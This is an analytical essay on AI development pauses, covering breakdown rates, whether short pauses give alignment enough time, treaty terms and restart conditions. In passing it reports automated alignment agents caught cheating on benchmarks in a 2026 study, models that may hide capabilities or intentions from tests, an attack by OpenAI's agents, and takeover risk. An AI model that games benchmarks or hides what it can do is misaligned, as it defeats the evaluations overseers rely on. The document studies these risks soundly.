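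A first pause may use up the support needed for a better one. If governments respond to an accident with a one-year pause, the vote on renewal comes a year later, when attention has probably faded. The chance of renewal, q, could then be far below 39%. Barnett and Scher instead expect much more political will and many more people working on the problem once a short pause is under way.

There is little evidence for either expectation. Biden's executive order suggests a third possibility, in which the rule ends but the staff remain. If that happened to Pause A, the register and the auditors might still be in place when the next accident made a pause popular again. That would have some value, but less than nine years of delay.

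Temporary rules can also lead people to expect them to end on schedule. If ten waiting periods in a row end on time without incident, companies will plan their releases around the expected end date, and an agency that extends the eleventh will look as if it is breaking a promise. Eisenhower's nuclear testing moratorium, which outlasted its planned year, is a mild counterexample. Lifland and colleagues propose an opening pause that ends when the next rule is ready, rather than on a fixed date. This protects against a gap between the two, provided the officials writing that rule don't give in to companies that want it finished early.

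### False reassurance

Voters who hear that companies now wait 60 days before using a new model may conclude that somebody has dealt with the problem, although Gould and Bostock's simulation found that the wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Measures that stop only a model's public release are worse, because customers see caution while the company keeps the stronger model for its own research. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures Project's second blog, opposes such delays unless development and internal use stop as well. OpenAI's October restart covered internal use of its most advanced systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, so holding back GPT-6.1 Astra shouldn't count as a slowdown in itself.

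A weak rule can still be better than no rule if people can see how weak it is. The agency could publish its estimate of the delay each measure causes, and outsiders could check those estimates against the capability index that Lifland and colleagues want. If the index kept rising at the same rate through a year of waiting periods, it would be unreasonable to call that year a slowdown.

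## Whether a pause shorter than alignment needs is worth having

Suppose alignment researchers need ten years to learn to build a superintelligence safely, but governments will agree to pause for only one. Whether that year is worth having depends on how the danger shrinks as research goes on. On a threshold view, the danger stays about the same until researchers solve the problem, so a pause that ends too soon only postpones the catastrophe. On a smooth view, every month of research removes some of the danger, so one year helps even if ten would be far better.

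Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei would slow to 50, but Häggström says the driver has to stop. This is close to a threshold view, because driving more slowly doesn't by itself keep the car from going over the edge. Slowing down still helps if the people in the car can use the extra time to find the edge, and the benefit of stopping lasts only if the fog lifts. Amodei thinks researchers can now see quite a lot.

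### How much danger a year might remove

In Gan's model of the smooth view, a month of safety research at its usual scale removes 8.3% of the danger from every later AI, so a year leaves 36% of it. Gan worked backwards to this figure from the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict safety rules causing about a year of delay would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%.

Laboratories could speed up safety research during a pause by giving it the chips no longer used for capabilities work. In the model, this gives safety research 11 times as much compute but makes it only 2.2 times as fast, because extra chips have diminishing returns. A one-year pause then lowers the chance of catastrophe to 15%. The table extends the calculation to longer pauses, assuming development afterwards follows its original path without a surge.

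| Length of pause | Usual amount of safety research | Freed chips moved to safety | Freed chips moved, research a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 year | 40% | 15% | 55% |
| 2 years | 18% | 3% | 37% |
| 3 years | 8% | 1% | 24% |
| 5 years | 3% | 1% | 10% |

Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so the last column is as defensible as the others. The figures also assume that what researchers learn from today's models applies fully to much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge stops applying by the time AI beats top experts, a one-year pause with the freed chips leaves a 31% risk instead of 15%.

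If safety research is as productive as in Gan's baseline, Pause A, the hypothetical one-year pause with a breakdown rate of 0.05 a year, does almost as well as Pause B, the ten-year pause with a rate of 0.3. Allowing for early collapse, the average remaining risk is about 16% under A and 13% under B. Most of the reduction in risk comes in the first year, and B is more likely to collapse during that year. If research is a quarter as productive, the remaining risk is 56% under A and 34% under B.

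In the same model, a pause has to reach a minimum length if governments set a hard standard. Gan's example caps the danger at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. A one-year pause cuts the total risk to 15% but still fails this test, because three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of development, when the models are strongest. To pass, the pause would have to last about 17 months if laboratories then returned to their usual amount of safety research, or three years if half the early knowledge faded, even if stronger models made later research more productive. Pause A can't last that long, while Pause B has a 65% chance of reaching 17 months and a 41% chance of reaching three years.

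### The chance that a pause lasts long enough

On a threshold view, A and B should be compared by their chance of outlasting the time researchers need, not by the average time they stay in force. Pause B averages 3.2 years, but it has only a 41% chance of lasting three years and a 22% chance of lasting five.

If they need exactly one year, A has a 95% chance of succeeding and B has a 74% chance. If they need exactly two years, A can't succeed and B has a 55% chance.

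Nobody knows the time needed, though. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that researchers are equally likely to succeed in any month, given that they haven't yet, with an average time of m years. Let a = 1/m be their rate of success. The chance that they finish during the pause is then

chance of success = a/(a + h) × (1 − e^(−(a + h)L))

The fraction is the chance that success comes before a breakdown. The bracket is the chance that either happens before the pause's planned end at L years.

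| Time needed | Pause A | Pause B |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 year | 95% | 74% |
| Exactly 2 years | 0% | 55% |
| Uncertain, averaging 3 months | 97% | 93% |
| Uncertain, averaging 2 years | 38% | 62% |
| Uncertain, averaging 10 years | 9% | 25% |

When the length of pause that alignment needs is uncertain, A beats B only if the average need is less than about five months. But A has some value whatever the average, even ten years, because the work might turn out easier than expected. Someone who believes in a threshold but doesn't know where it lies should therefore value a short pause in much the same way as someone who thinks the benefit grows smoothly with length.

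The formula favors short pauses because it makes early success fairly likely. If the time needed were instead equally likely to be anything from five to 15 years, which also averages ten, A's chance would fall from 9% to zero and B's from 25% to 6%. These estimates therefore depend heavily on whether a person who says "about ten years" would be surprised by a solution in one.

### Time that laboratories have anyway

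These percentages count only the time during the pause. Research also goes on before dangerous AI arrives, so a pause only has to provide the rest of the time alignment needs. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, gives a median estimate of early 2028 for the arrival of superintelligence without a slowdown, about 15 months away.

If alignment takes exactly two years, the shortfall is nine months. If development resumed at its old speed after the pause, Pause A would have a 96% chance of covering that shortfall and Pause B an 80% chance. The one-year pause would then be the better of the two instead of useless.

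A catch-up surge would reverse that result. Under Gan's growth law, a year's pause beginning 15 months before superintelligence delays it by only about six months. Researchers would have 21 months in all, three short of the two years they need, though a full year's delay would have been enough. Pause B would have to last about 17 months to give them enough time, and it has a 66% chance of lasting that long.

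If the time alignment needs is uncertain but averages two years, and there is no surge, researchers have a 46% chance of finishing in time without a pause, 67% with A and 80% with B. If it averages ten years, the chances are 12%, 20% and 33%. All of these chances are lower for someone who expects dangerous AI sooner than Jurkovic does. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, whatever the date.

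### Why estimates of the need differ

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, refused to sign the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, but he wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) that such a pause would be "better than no moratorium". He thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. Getting from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023 took more than 60 years, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He also argued that researchers can't learn to do this by trial and error, because the first serious mistake with a superintelligence would kill everyone.

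That last argument is the strongest reason for a threshold view. Engineers normally improve a technology by studying its failures, and if the failure that matters most leaves no survivors, they need to solve the whole problem beforehand. Its weak point is the assumption that failures of weaker systems teach little. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July harmed nobody, but it has already changed how several laboratories work.

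If alignment needs 30 years, a pause that lasts long enough would be extremely hard to achieve. Even with no end date, Pause B would have about one chance in 8,000 of lasting that long. A pause would need a breakdown rate of 0.023 a year, half of Pause A's, to have an even chance. On the more hopeful reading of the five historical cases, the rate is about 0.04 a year, which gives a 30% chance.

MIRI's later treaty paper is less definite about how long a pause must last. Scher and colleagues write that a shorter pause, such as five years, might reduce risk substantially but might not be enough. They prefer to prepare for a long halt because governments could end it early if alignment turned out to be easier. That argument works if governments would end it early and if asking for decades doesn't prevent an agreement.

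Part of a pause is for checking that alignment methods work. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the halt only when alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems and agree about which methods work. A one-year pause can't produce that record, even if researchers find the right method in the first month. Scher and colleagues also want years to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, which would remain even if alignment were solved quickly.

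Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The AI Futures Project doesn't believe people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help on safety research. Lifland calls the companies' plans for that help nebulous.

Amodei is the most optimistic of these writers, since he expects current models to teach researchers a great deal about how AI goes wrong. He added in November that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices and that good choices can make it very small. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely.

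Amodei and Lifland disagree partly because they use different standards. Amodei claims only that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland asks what would make it very small. Both could be right under Gan's illustrative numbers, in which a year with the usual amount of safety research cuts the risk from 75% to 40%, but getting it below 5% takes almost four years. Lifland would probably expect slower progress than that, though, and he and Amodei also disagree about how well lessons from today's models will carry over.

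Gould and Bostock estimate that the 60-day wait Amodei proposes would gain only about four months. If those months were as useful as a pause of the same length at the start of Gan's scenario, with safety research at its usual scale, they would lower the risk from 75% to about 62%. The actual reduction would probably be smaller because much of the delay comes late in development. In Gan's model, a month of delay lowers the risk less at that stage than at the start, since the AI already in use is more dangerous and less of the danger lies ahead.

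### When no short pause could be enough

Rob Bensinger of MIRI has defended short pauses without expecting anyone to solve alignment during them. In the 2023 debate, some people feared that a two-year pause would achieve little and make later progress more abrupt. Bensinger replied that if superhuman AI is three years away, researchers have no realistic prospect of aligning it in time, whether progress is smooth or not. He thought a halt of several decades might work, so it was worth making the hopeless plan of aligning AI within three years slightly worse to make that halt more likely. Even if a two-year pause gained only six months, he argued, governments would have six more months to act.

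Another commenter replied with a different estimate, supposing that people have a 50% chance of controlling AI if they get three years of steady progress, but only a 10% chance if a pause collapses and leaves 18 months of fast progress. On those odds, the pause is a bad bet unless it has a good chance of leading to a longer halt.

To be worthwhile, a short pause needs some chance of becoming a long one, and how much depends on the odds of success people expect without a pause. If a long pause would succeed 90% of the time (an invented figure), the short pause needs a 50% chance of becoming a long one on the commenter's numbers. If the chance of success without a pause were 1%, and a short pause that led nowhere reduced it to zero, the short pause would need only about a 1% chance. People who are almost certain of disaster should therefore accept nearly any pause, while people who think the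 odds are even should care a lot about how it ends.

The commenter also doubted that a pause would lead to a longer halt, because a pause delays the new models that would give governments stronger evidence of danger. Safety research on existing models can supply evidence too, though a failed attempt to fix a model is less likely to make the news than a new model.

### Whether AI can shorten the work

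The best hope for a short pause is that AI does much of the alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten known faults that public benchmarks already measured, including deception, flattery of users and vulnerability to tricks that get round a model's safety rules.

Five AI agents worked on each fault. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes and used the score to improve its next attempt. A run lasted up to 48 hours. A separate test that the agents never saw showed whether a method had really changed the model's behaviour. The best methods reduced all ten faults on that test and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

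Twenty-eight experienced human researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each of the seven faults that had one. They cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results.

The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts. The target models were also far smaller than frontier models. More worryingly, monitors caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by secretly using benchmark data, and may have missed other cases.

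The agents succeeded at problems that somebody had already reduced to a score. People still seem to matter in turning a vague worry into a good test. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how researchers and AI agents create benchmarks together and found that humans still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. It also found that current agents weren't good enough at finding cheating.

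AI may speed up some alignment work much more than the rest. Suppose alignment takes two years, half of it spent on problems with a reliable score, and AI does that half ten times faster. The total falls to 1.1 years. Pause B's chance of lasting long enough rises from 55% to 72%, but Pause A still ends five weeks too soon. If 90% of the work had a reliable score, the total would fall to less than five months, and Pause A would have a 98% chance of lasting long enough. The share of the work that people can check automatically may matter more than how fast the AI works.

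Faster research could also make people stop too early. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research done by AI could lead people to believe a badly misaligned system is safe, even if no AI is trying to deceive them. Researchers can't test a superintelligence's alignment directly, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and then judge how much the results tell them. Errors in that judgment are hard to see. AI agents with the same training would tend to make the same mistakes, and they would produce so much work that it would be hard to notice when many apparently separate findings depend on one bad assumption.

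This changes the value of AI help for pauses of different lengths. If AI help cuts the time to an apparent solution from two years to one, but a third of the solutions are wrong in ways nobody catches, Pause A's chance of real success rises from zero to 63%. Pause B's falls from 55% to 49%, because the longer pause already had a fair chance of leaving time for the slower, more reliable work. B gains from the faster research only if fewer than about a quarter of the solutions are wrong.

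Scher and colleagues also doubt that the plan can start safely. Early AI systems may be unable to solve the hard problems quickly, and building more capable ones would bring back the danger the pause was meant to avoid. The systems would also have to be aligned already, or people would have to get useful work out of misaligned ones. Scher and colleagues consider both unlikely and hard to verify. Their case is weaker for the kind of work Chen and colleagues automated, because existing models can do it and a pause would let it continue.

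AI systems would be better at research during a later pause. Gan tested a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive during the 18 months of development and half of the early knowledge fades. In that case, the best time to start a one-year pause was about nine months in, but waiting lowered the risk only from 30% to 27%. That is a small benefit given the chance that a pause would no longer be possible by then.

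### If the year is not enough

A year of research can still produce partial safeguards, such as better ways to stop a model from deceiving its users or to get useful work from a model that nobody fully trusts. These would make the next generation of models safer even if they failed on a superintelligence. On a strict threshold view, where only a full solution to alignment counts, they matter only if the safer models then help solve the rest of the problem. They could also improve models' test results without fixing the underlying problem, and companies could then move faster.

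The year would also show how hard the problem is, and Gan's calculations suggest what that knowledge is worth. Suppose a regulator wants to guarantee the monthly cap on danger while delaying AI by no more than a year. If safety research might be only 69% as productive as the baseline, customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years under Gan's main method. If the regulator could rule out anything worse than the baseline, the smallest possible loss would be 4.1%. Below 57% of the baseline, no plan could meet both limits, and the regulator would have to allow a longer delay or accept more danger.

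A one-year pause can't settle that number, since researchers could test their methods only on models that already exist. They could still check whether a fix developed on one model works on a much larger one, and whether faults return after further training. Good results would strengthen Amodei's case for a year or two. If fixes kept failing on larger models, governments would have a reason to extend the pause before anyone had built something more dangerous.

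## Treaty terms that make a pause last, and the risk of lasting too long

Negotiators choose how long a pause should run, how a party may leave it and what the rules cover, though they can't control elections or a rival's algorithms. Their choices affect the breakdown rate, and some also make a pause hard to end once people no longer need it. Most research on such terms concerns trade and climate treaties, so only part of it carries over to AI.

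### Why governments choose end dates

A government that signs a ten-year agreement doesn't know how much it will benefit in the sixth year. Most governments deal with this uncertainty by setting an end date. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) found that the typical agreement in a random sample has a limited term, as do more than 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones.

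*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) uses the International Coffee Agreement of 1962 to explain how an end date can make a promise more believable. The agreement gave each exporting country a quota to keep prices up. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers with growing harvests wanted room to expand. Talks on a permanent deal would have deadlocked over the quotas, but every country could accept them for a few years and then bargain again. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the 1962 agreement to 30.8% in the 1983 one, and cooperation outlasted each agreement.

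China's position in an AI pause would resemble the African exporters' position. A pause would freeze the American lead, much as the naval treaty of 1922 froze Japan's fleet at three-fifths of the American one. Japan eventually left the treaty over that ratio. China might find it easier to accept and keep a first term of two or three years, after which the parties would renegotiate their shares of compute. The United States would have to accept that its share could shrink.

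When a pause begins, neither side can be sure which of them it will favour. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models agreements like this, which any party can leave at any time and which favour one side, though nobody knows which until disputes arise. A party that gradually discovers it is on the losing side has a reason to leave, but a set date for renegotiation encourages it to wait.

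Short terms are less useful when the parties can't tell how the agreement is working. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), Koremenos calls this problem noise, meaning changes in outcomes that the agreement didn't cause. If a Chinese model improved sharply during a pause, Washington might not know whether the cause was cheating, a better algorithm or a badly designed test. A first term should therefore last long enough for inspectors to collect useful data, which probably means more than a few months.

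The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the case study in that paper, had a first term of 25 years. Its text then required a conference to extend it either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, with no option to let it lapse. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

An end date can also speed up negotiations. In a random sample of agreements, *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that those without one took twice as long to negotiate. Governments may leave out end dates mostly when the subject is difficult, so the date itself may not save that much time. But if superintelligence is about 15 months away, as Jurkovic estimates, negotiating a treaty in one year instead of two could put it in place in time.

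### What happens on the last day

An end date weakens an agreement because everyone prepares for it. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) describes how this happens in climate agreements, where countries agree on emissions but decide for themselves how much to invest in clean energy. A country that has already invested can cut emissions cheaply, so in the next negotiation the others press it to cut more. Each country foresees this and invests less as the next negotiation approaches. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and it is a reason to prefer long terms. But nobody knows what the right limits will be in 20 years, which is a reason to prefer short ones. The best length depends on which problem is worse.

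During an AI pause, the comparable investments are those that make the pause easier to live with, such as moving researchers to safety work or developing narrow tools. Chips and unused algorithms have the opposite effect, because the country that could restart fastest can demand the most at the next negotiation. Governments would therefore be tempted to prepare for a race in the last months of a term. Harstad also finds that terms should be longer when one country's investments benefit the others, as safety research would.

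Harstad prefers to keep the old limits in force until the parties agree on new ones. A country that has adapted to the limits is then in a stronger bargaining position, which gives countries a reason to adapt. The initial limits can even be stricter than anyone expects to keep, because the parties will loosen them later. An AI treaty could use the same design by setting a low cap on training compute that stays in force until the parties vote to raise it. Climate negotiators also planned to avoid a gap between agreements by giving the Kyoto Protocol an eight-year second term, so that it would last until the Paris Agreement's pledges took effect.

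American laws show how much it matters whether a measure expires by default. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and the ban expired in 2004 without Congress having to repeal it, although most Americans polled wanted to keep it. But temporary measures can also become permanent. In 2006 Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance powers that the Patriot Act had granted temporarily.

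If the parties vote on renewal every two years and the pause has an 80% chance of surviving each vote, the votes add about 0.11 a year to the breakdown rate. The table gives the expected number of years in force for a ten-year pause with such votes, and for one that continues unless the parties vote to end it. The second has an assumed 95% chance of surviving each vote. All the figures are invented, as they were for Pauses A and B.

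| Arrangement | Breakdown rate 0.3 | Breakdown rate 0.2 | Breakdown rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No votes | 3.2 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Continues unless voted down | 3.0 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Lapses unless renewed | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.6 |

Votes shorten a pause if they change nothing else. But if the chance to renegotiate lowered Pause B's rate from 0.3 to 0.2, the pause would last longer on average even if it lapsed by default, and almost a year longer if it continued by default. Negotiators who want regular reviews should therefore have the pause continue unless a vote ends it.

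### Leaving with notice, and leaving for a while

Most treaties without an end date let a party withdraw after giving notice. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000), the economist Scott Barrett points out that heavy penalties for breaking the rules achieve little if leaving is free, because a state that withdraws properly no longer has to comply. If the members can deter a state from leaving, they can also deter it from cheating, because leaving is the larger offence and takes a larger punishment to deter.

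A threatened punishment works only if the other members would carry it out, and sanctions usually hurt those who impose them too. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, members threaten to restrict trade with countries that don't join. They have reason to follow through, since otherwise the banned production would move to non-members. When Russia threatened not to comply, the implied threat of trade restrictions was enough to make it comply.

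A threat to stop selling AI chips to countries that leave a pause would be believable, because chips sold to such a country would help it overtake the remaining members. The threat is strong against a country that imports its chips. The two most important members would be the hardest to keep in the pause, because the threat is weaker against China, which makes some of its own chips, and weakest against the United States, whose companies design most of the best ones.

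An AI agreement should also require a country that halts its withdrawal to give the full notice again if it later decides to leave. North Korea gave the required three months' notice of leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and suspended its withdrawal with one day to go. In 2003 it claimed that only one day of notice remained.

An escape clause lets a party openly break a rule, temporarily or up to a stated limit, without leaving the agreement. Trade agreements often let governments protect a struggling industry this way, so that pressure at home doesn't force them to withdraw. Baccini, Dür and Elsig, in *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design*, found that trade agreements that demand more tend to be more flexible, although the link is weaker for democracies.

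Escape clauses are riskier in an AI treaty, because nobody can reliably undo six months of frontier training. A safer clause would cover actions that governments can reverse, such as giving an existing model extra computing power during an epidemic. Governments could also agree in advance on a limited response to a country outside the pause. The Second London Naval Treaty, signed in 1936 without Japan, let its members exceed its limits if an outsider did. In 1938 they used this clause to raise the maximum size of battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons, and the treaty remained in force. An AI treaty could let members train up to the level of the best outside model, but no further.

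### A slowdown for many or a full stop for a few

A treaty can require a lot from a few countries or a little from many. Barrett argues that the second kind, "broad but shallow", is often better when the total cost of solving the problem falls as more countries take part. *Consensus Treaties* (Barrett, 2002) develops this into a formal theory in which countries choose the most ambitious treaty that everyone would still join. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* likewise finds that broad, shallow and short-lived agreements leave countries better off than narrow, deep and long-lived ones. In that model, membership can also start small and grow over time.

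For AI, the argument applies mainly to the few countries near the frontier. Every additional member of a climate treaty helps, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted. A country with no advanced chips adds little to an AI pause by joining, unless foreign companies could rent data centres there. But if one country with a strong AI industry stayed out, it could make the others' sacrifice pointless.

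Harstad's model of compliance gives a reason to expect a mild slowdown to hold better than a full stop. Each country weighs what it would save by breaking the agreement now against the cooperation it would lose later, and the more the agreement demands, the more a country saves by breaking it. Suppose countries care half as much about each period as about the one before, and any detected breach ends cooperation for good. If inspectors detect every breach, countries will keep even the most beneficial agreement. If they detect half, countries will keep an agreement that demands at most two-thirds as much, and if they detect a quarter, at most 40% as much.

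However, the depth of an AI treaty affects how easily breaches are detected, because a full stop is easier to check than a limit on research compute. If inspectors would catch every breach of a full stop but only a quarter of the breaches of a slowdown that demanded half as much, the slowdown would fail and the full stop would hold. This favours starting with a full stop and loosening the rules as inspectors improve, roughly the order Lifland and colleagues suggest.

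*International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* adds that the best depth of cooperation is lower when a country may leave. This result assumes that an agreement's depth affects the chance of exit. This assumption is plausible for AI companies' home governments, which would hear more complaints about a full stop than about a 60-day wait.

### How the length affects who joins

In simple models of climate treaties, no more than three countries join. Each new member leads the others to cut emissions more, so staying out and benefiting from their cuts becomes more attractive as the group grows. This limit is less of a problem for frontier AI, since the United States, China and one other country might account for most of its development.

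*Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2012) shows how members can attract more countries by choosing the length of the treaty after they know who has joined. Suppose everyone expects 20 countries to join and one stays out. The other 19 could sign a long treaty without it, but they may prefer a short one if they expect it to join next time. Because of the hold-up problem, members invest little in clean energy during a short treaty, so the climate gets worse for the country outside too. Staying out is therefore worse for that country than it would be if the others had signed a long treaty.

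Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* gives formulas for the largest group of countries that would hold together. If countries value the next period at 90% of the present one, and clean technology costs about as much as using less energy, up to 21 can join. If the technology costs 50% more, the limit is six. Harstad concludes that negotiators shouldn't announce a treaty's length until countries have committed to joining or staying out.

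The same tactic might work for AI, though for a different reason. A country that stays out of a pause to catch up wants the others to stop for as long as possible. If the members offered to pause for ten years with that country but only one year without it, it would gain much less by staying out. The threat would be believable because the members would want a short pause if a rival was catching up. A campaign that demands a ten-year pause regardless of who joins gives up this way of persuading countries to join.

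The threat is weak when a short agreement does little harm to outsiders. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) found this in the climate model when countries can also quickly build a cheap clean technology. Members then keep investing even under a short treaty, and large groups no longer form. In AI, a one-year pause would similarly do little harm to an outsider that could catch up within a year.

### Exemptions for medicine and narrow uses

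Exemptions for uses such as medicine reduce the losses from a pause, including the most visible one, patients who go without cures, so they should lower the breakdown rate. But a company could train a general model and call it a medical one. Nuclear agreements had this problem in 1974, when India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

A rule that exempts systems by their properties is harder to abuse than one that exempts them by purpose. Many scientific models, such as those that predict protein shapes, need far less compute than a frontier chatbot and would fall below most proposed limits without an exemption. A regulator could allow larger ones if developers trained them only on biological data and inspectors confirmed that they couldn't write software or do AI research. New exemptions should also expire unless renewed, since the burden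 of proof ought to fall on whoever wants to train.

Exempting narrow medical AI from a pause would not satisfy people who expect cures to come from superintelligence itself. A commenter on *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* guessed that cures for ageing might be 50 to 100 years away with superintelligence and more than 1,000 years away under a pause.

### Pauses that start at a danger sign

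A conditional pause begins only when tests show that a model has become dangerous. In the 2023 debate, one participant suggested starting the pause when a model could do most of the tasks involved in copying itself and surviving without human help. Developers would then stop until they had good evidence that the danger was under control.

Supporters of this design expect such a pause to last longer than one that starts today. Stronger models provide clearer evidence of danger, which should make governments more willing to wait. More people can also accept the principle of not building a clearly dangerous system, and nobody has to stop anything they are already doing when the rule passes.

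The published reply was that each day of pause would cost more too. If the next generation of models could automate another 1 to 7% of a country's economy, a month's delay in an economy of $30 trillion would postpone work worth roughly $25 billion to $175 billion. Competition would probably be fiercer by then. How long governments are willing to wait depends on how the danger compares with the cost, and both would have grown. The supporter who made the original argument accepted this point but guessed that fear would still outweigh the cost, since governments had shut down much of their economies during the COVID-19 pandemic. The supporter worried more that governments would come to see AI as vital to national security.

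Events in 2026 partly support each side. A frightening incident led OpenAI to stop training its most capable models, which no open letter had achieved. But the stop was costly for the company and lasted only 11 days.

A conditional pause also has to start in time. Suppose that clearer evidence halves Pause B's breakdown rate to 0.15, so that a ten-year pause lasts 5.2 years on average instead of 3.2. Waiting for a danger sign then gives more expected delay if the chance of missing the sign is below about 39%. If rising costs cancel the benefit of better evidence and the rate stays at 0.3, any chance of missing the sign makes waiting worse. Tests can miss the sign because they are badly designed or because a model hides what it can do.

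These figures count only delay. A later pause also gives researchers stronger models to study, which was another of the supporters' main arguments.

### A pause that outlives its purpose

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett worried instead that a pause could last too long. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no predictable end date. They could do this by passing a law, by extending a temporary pause, or by setting rules so strict that they amounted to a ban, as Barnett thinks has happened to new nuclear plants in the United States.

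Barnett illustrates the third route with Germany, where a three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident became part of a permanent phase-out. This example is weaker than it looks because Germany had already planned to close its reactors before the accident. Moratoria on human cloning are a better example because they have become laws with no obvious end.

AI pauses could be especially hard to end because the danger that worries people most is an AI that hides its intentions even under close examination. If developers had to prove that a new system wasn't doing this, Barnett doubted they could do it within decades and thought it might take centuries. The overhang would make a restart look more dangerous every year. People who feared for their jobs or liked things as they were might also defend the pause.

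The cost would go beyond lost medicines and wealth. Barnett estimated that training an AI as capable as a person might eventually take about 10²⁴ operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has halved every two to three years, so even a ban that made chips 11 times as expensive would buy only about a decade. Barnett concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would probably need a "global police state", whose habits might survive after the pause ended. (Barnett accepted that even this would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe.)

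One commenter replied that people and governments would almost certainly end a pause before accepting totalitarian rule. Barnett answered that about 26% of people already live in closed autocracies. Another reply was that governments could also stop improvements in chips and algorithms, to keep AI from becoming so cheap that enforcing a pause would require mass surveillance. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted tries to do this, but it would require restrictions on research, which are more intrusive than inspections of data centres.

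MIRI's Barnett and Scher, who support a long halt, compare possible futures and give a global halt a low risk of war, misuse and loss of control but a medium risk of locking in a bad political order. They also call the halt an incomplete strategy.

How likely a pause is to last too long depends on its breakdown rate, which nobody knows. At a rate of 0.3 a year, a pause with no end date has a 5% chance of lasting more than ten years. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.55, that chance is about 30%, and the chance of lasting more than 30 years is 11%. Fear of a permanent pause is therefore reasonable for someone who thinks a pause might prove durable, and much less so for someone who is sure it would be fragile.

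### Restart conditions and who judges them

Besides renewal votes, a treaty can guard against a pause that never ends by stating in advance what would justify a restart, using conditions that researchers could meet. Proof of safety is a bad condition if no one can ever supply it. A limit on estimated risk is better, especially if the parties compare it with the risk of waiting longer. They could also require that methods keep working on larger models, that independent teams agree on the results and that inspectors can monitor each stage of the restart. A commenter on Matthew Barnett's post thought that even a decades-long pause would be worthwhile if it gave a 20% chance of being 80% sure of safety.

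The American pause on funding for experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous began in 2014. It ended in 2017, when officials adopted a procedure for reviewing each proposed experiment, without having to prove that all such experiments were safe.

Somebody still has to decide whether the conditions have been met, and the voting rule affects both the risk of approving a dangerous restart and the risk of rejecting a safe one. Suppose three independent panels vote each year on whether to restart. Each panel has a 70% chance of approving a safe restart and a 20% chance of approving a dangerous one.

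| Votes needed to restart | Chance per vote of approving a safe restart | Chance per vote of approving a dangerous restart | Chance of approving a dangerous restart within five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 97% | 49% | 96% |
| Two of three | 78% | 10% | 42% |
| All three | 34% | 1% | 4% |

Requiring all three panels to agree makes a dangerous restart unlikely, but approving a safe one would take three years of annual votes on average. A simple majority works well for a single vote but badly for repeated ones, because a tired or mistaken majority gets a new chance to approve a restart every year. Voting every two or three years would reduce that risk. In practice the panels would share data and methods, so they would often make the same mistakes, and a unanimous vote would give less protection than the table suggests.

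Governments would probably judge less impartially than technical panels, since the country that is behind would gain from a long pause and the one with the most chips would gain from a restart. The parties could ask the panels to judge the evidence and let governments decide only whether to accept the findings. In the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the United States and China, the two countries with the most at stake, lead the governing council, and either could withdraw without a vote. If withdrawing has few consequences, the rule in practice is the one in the first row of the table, whatever the treaty requires.

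## Choosing which pause to demand

Campaigners and legislators who want a pause usually have to lead with one demand, because they have limited attention and credibility to spend. A good demand has to be one that governments might adopt, and it has to last long enough to be useful. The chance that it achieves its purpose is therefore

chance of adoption × chance that the pause lasts long enough

Suppose Pause A (one year, with a breakdown rate of 0.05 a year) has a 50% chance of adoption, and Pause B (ten years, with a breakdown rate of 0.3 a year) has a 10% chance. Both adoption figures are invented. The table multiplies each one by the chance that the pause lasts until the alignment work is finished.

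| Time alignment needs | Chance that demanding A succeeds | Chance that demanding B succeeds | A leads if its chance of adoption is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 year | 48% | 7% | 0.8 times B's |
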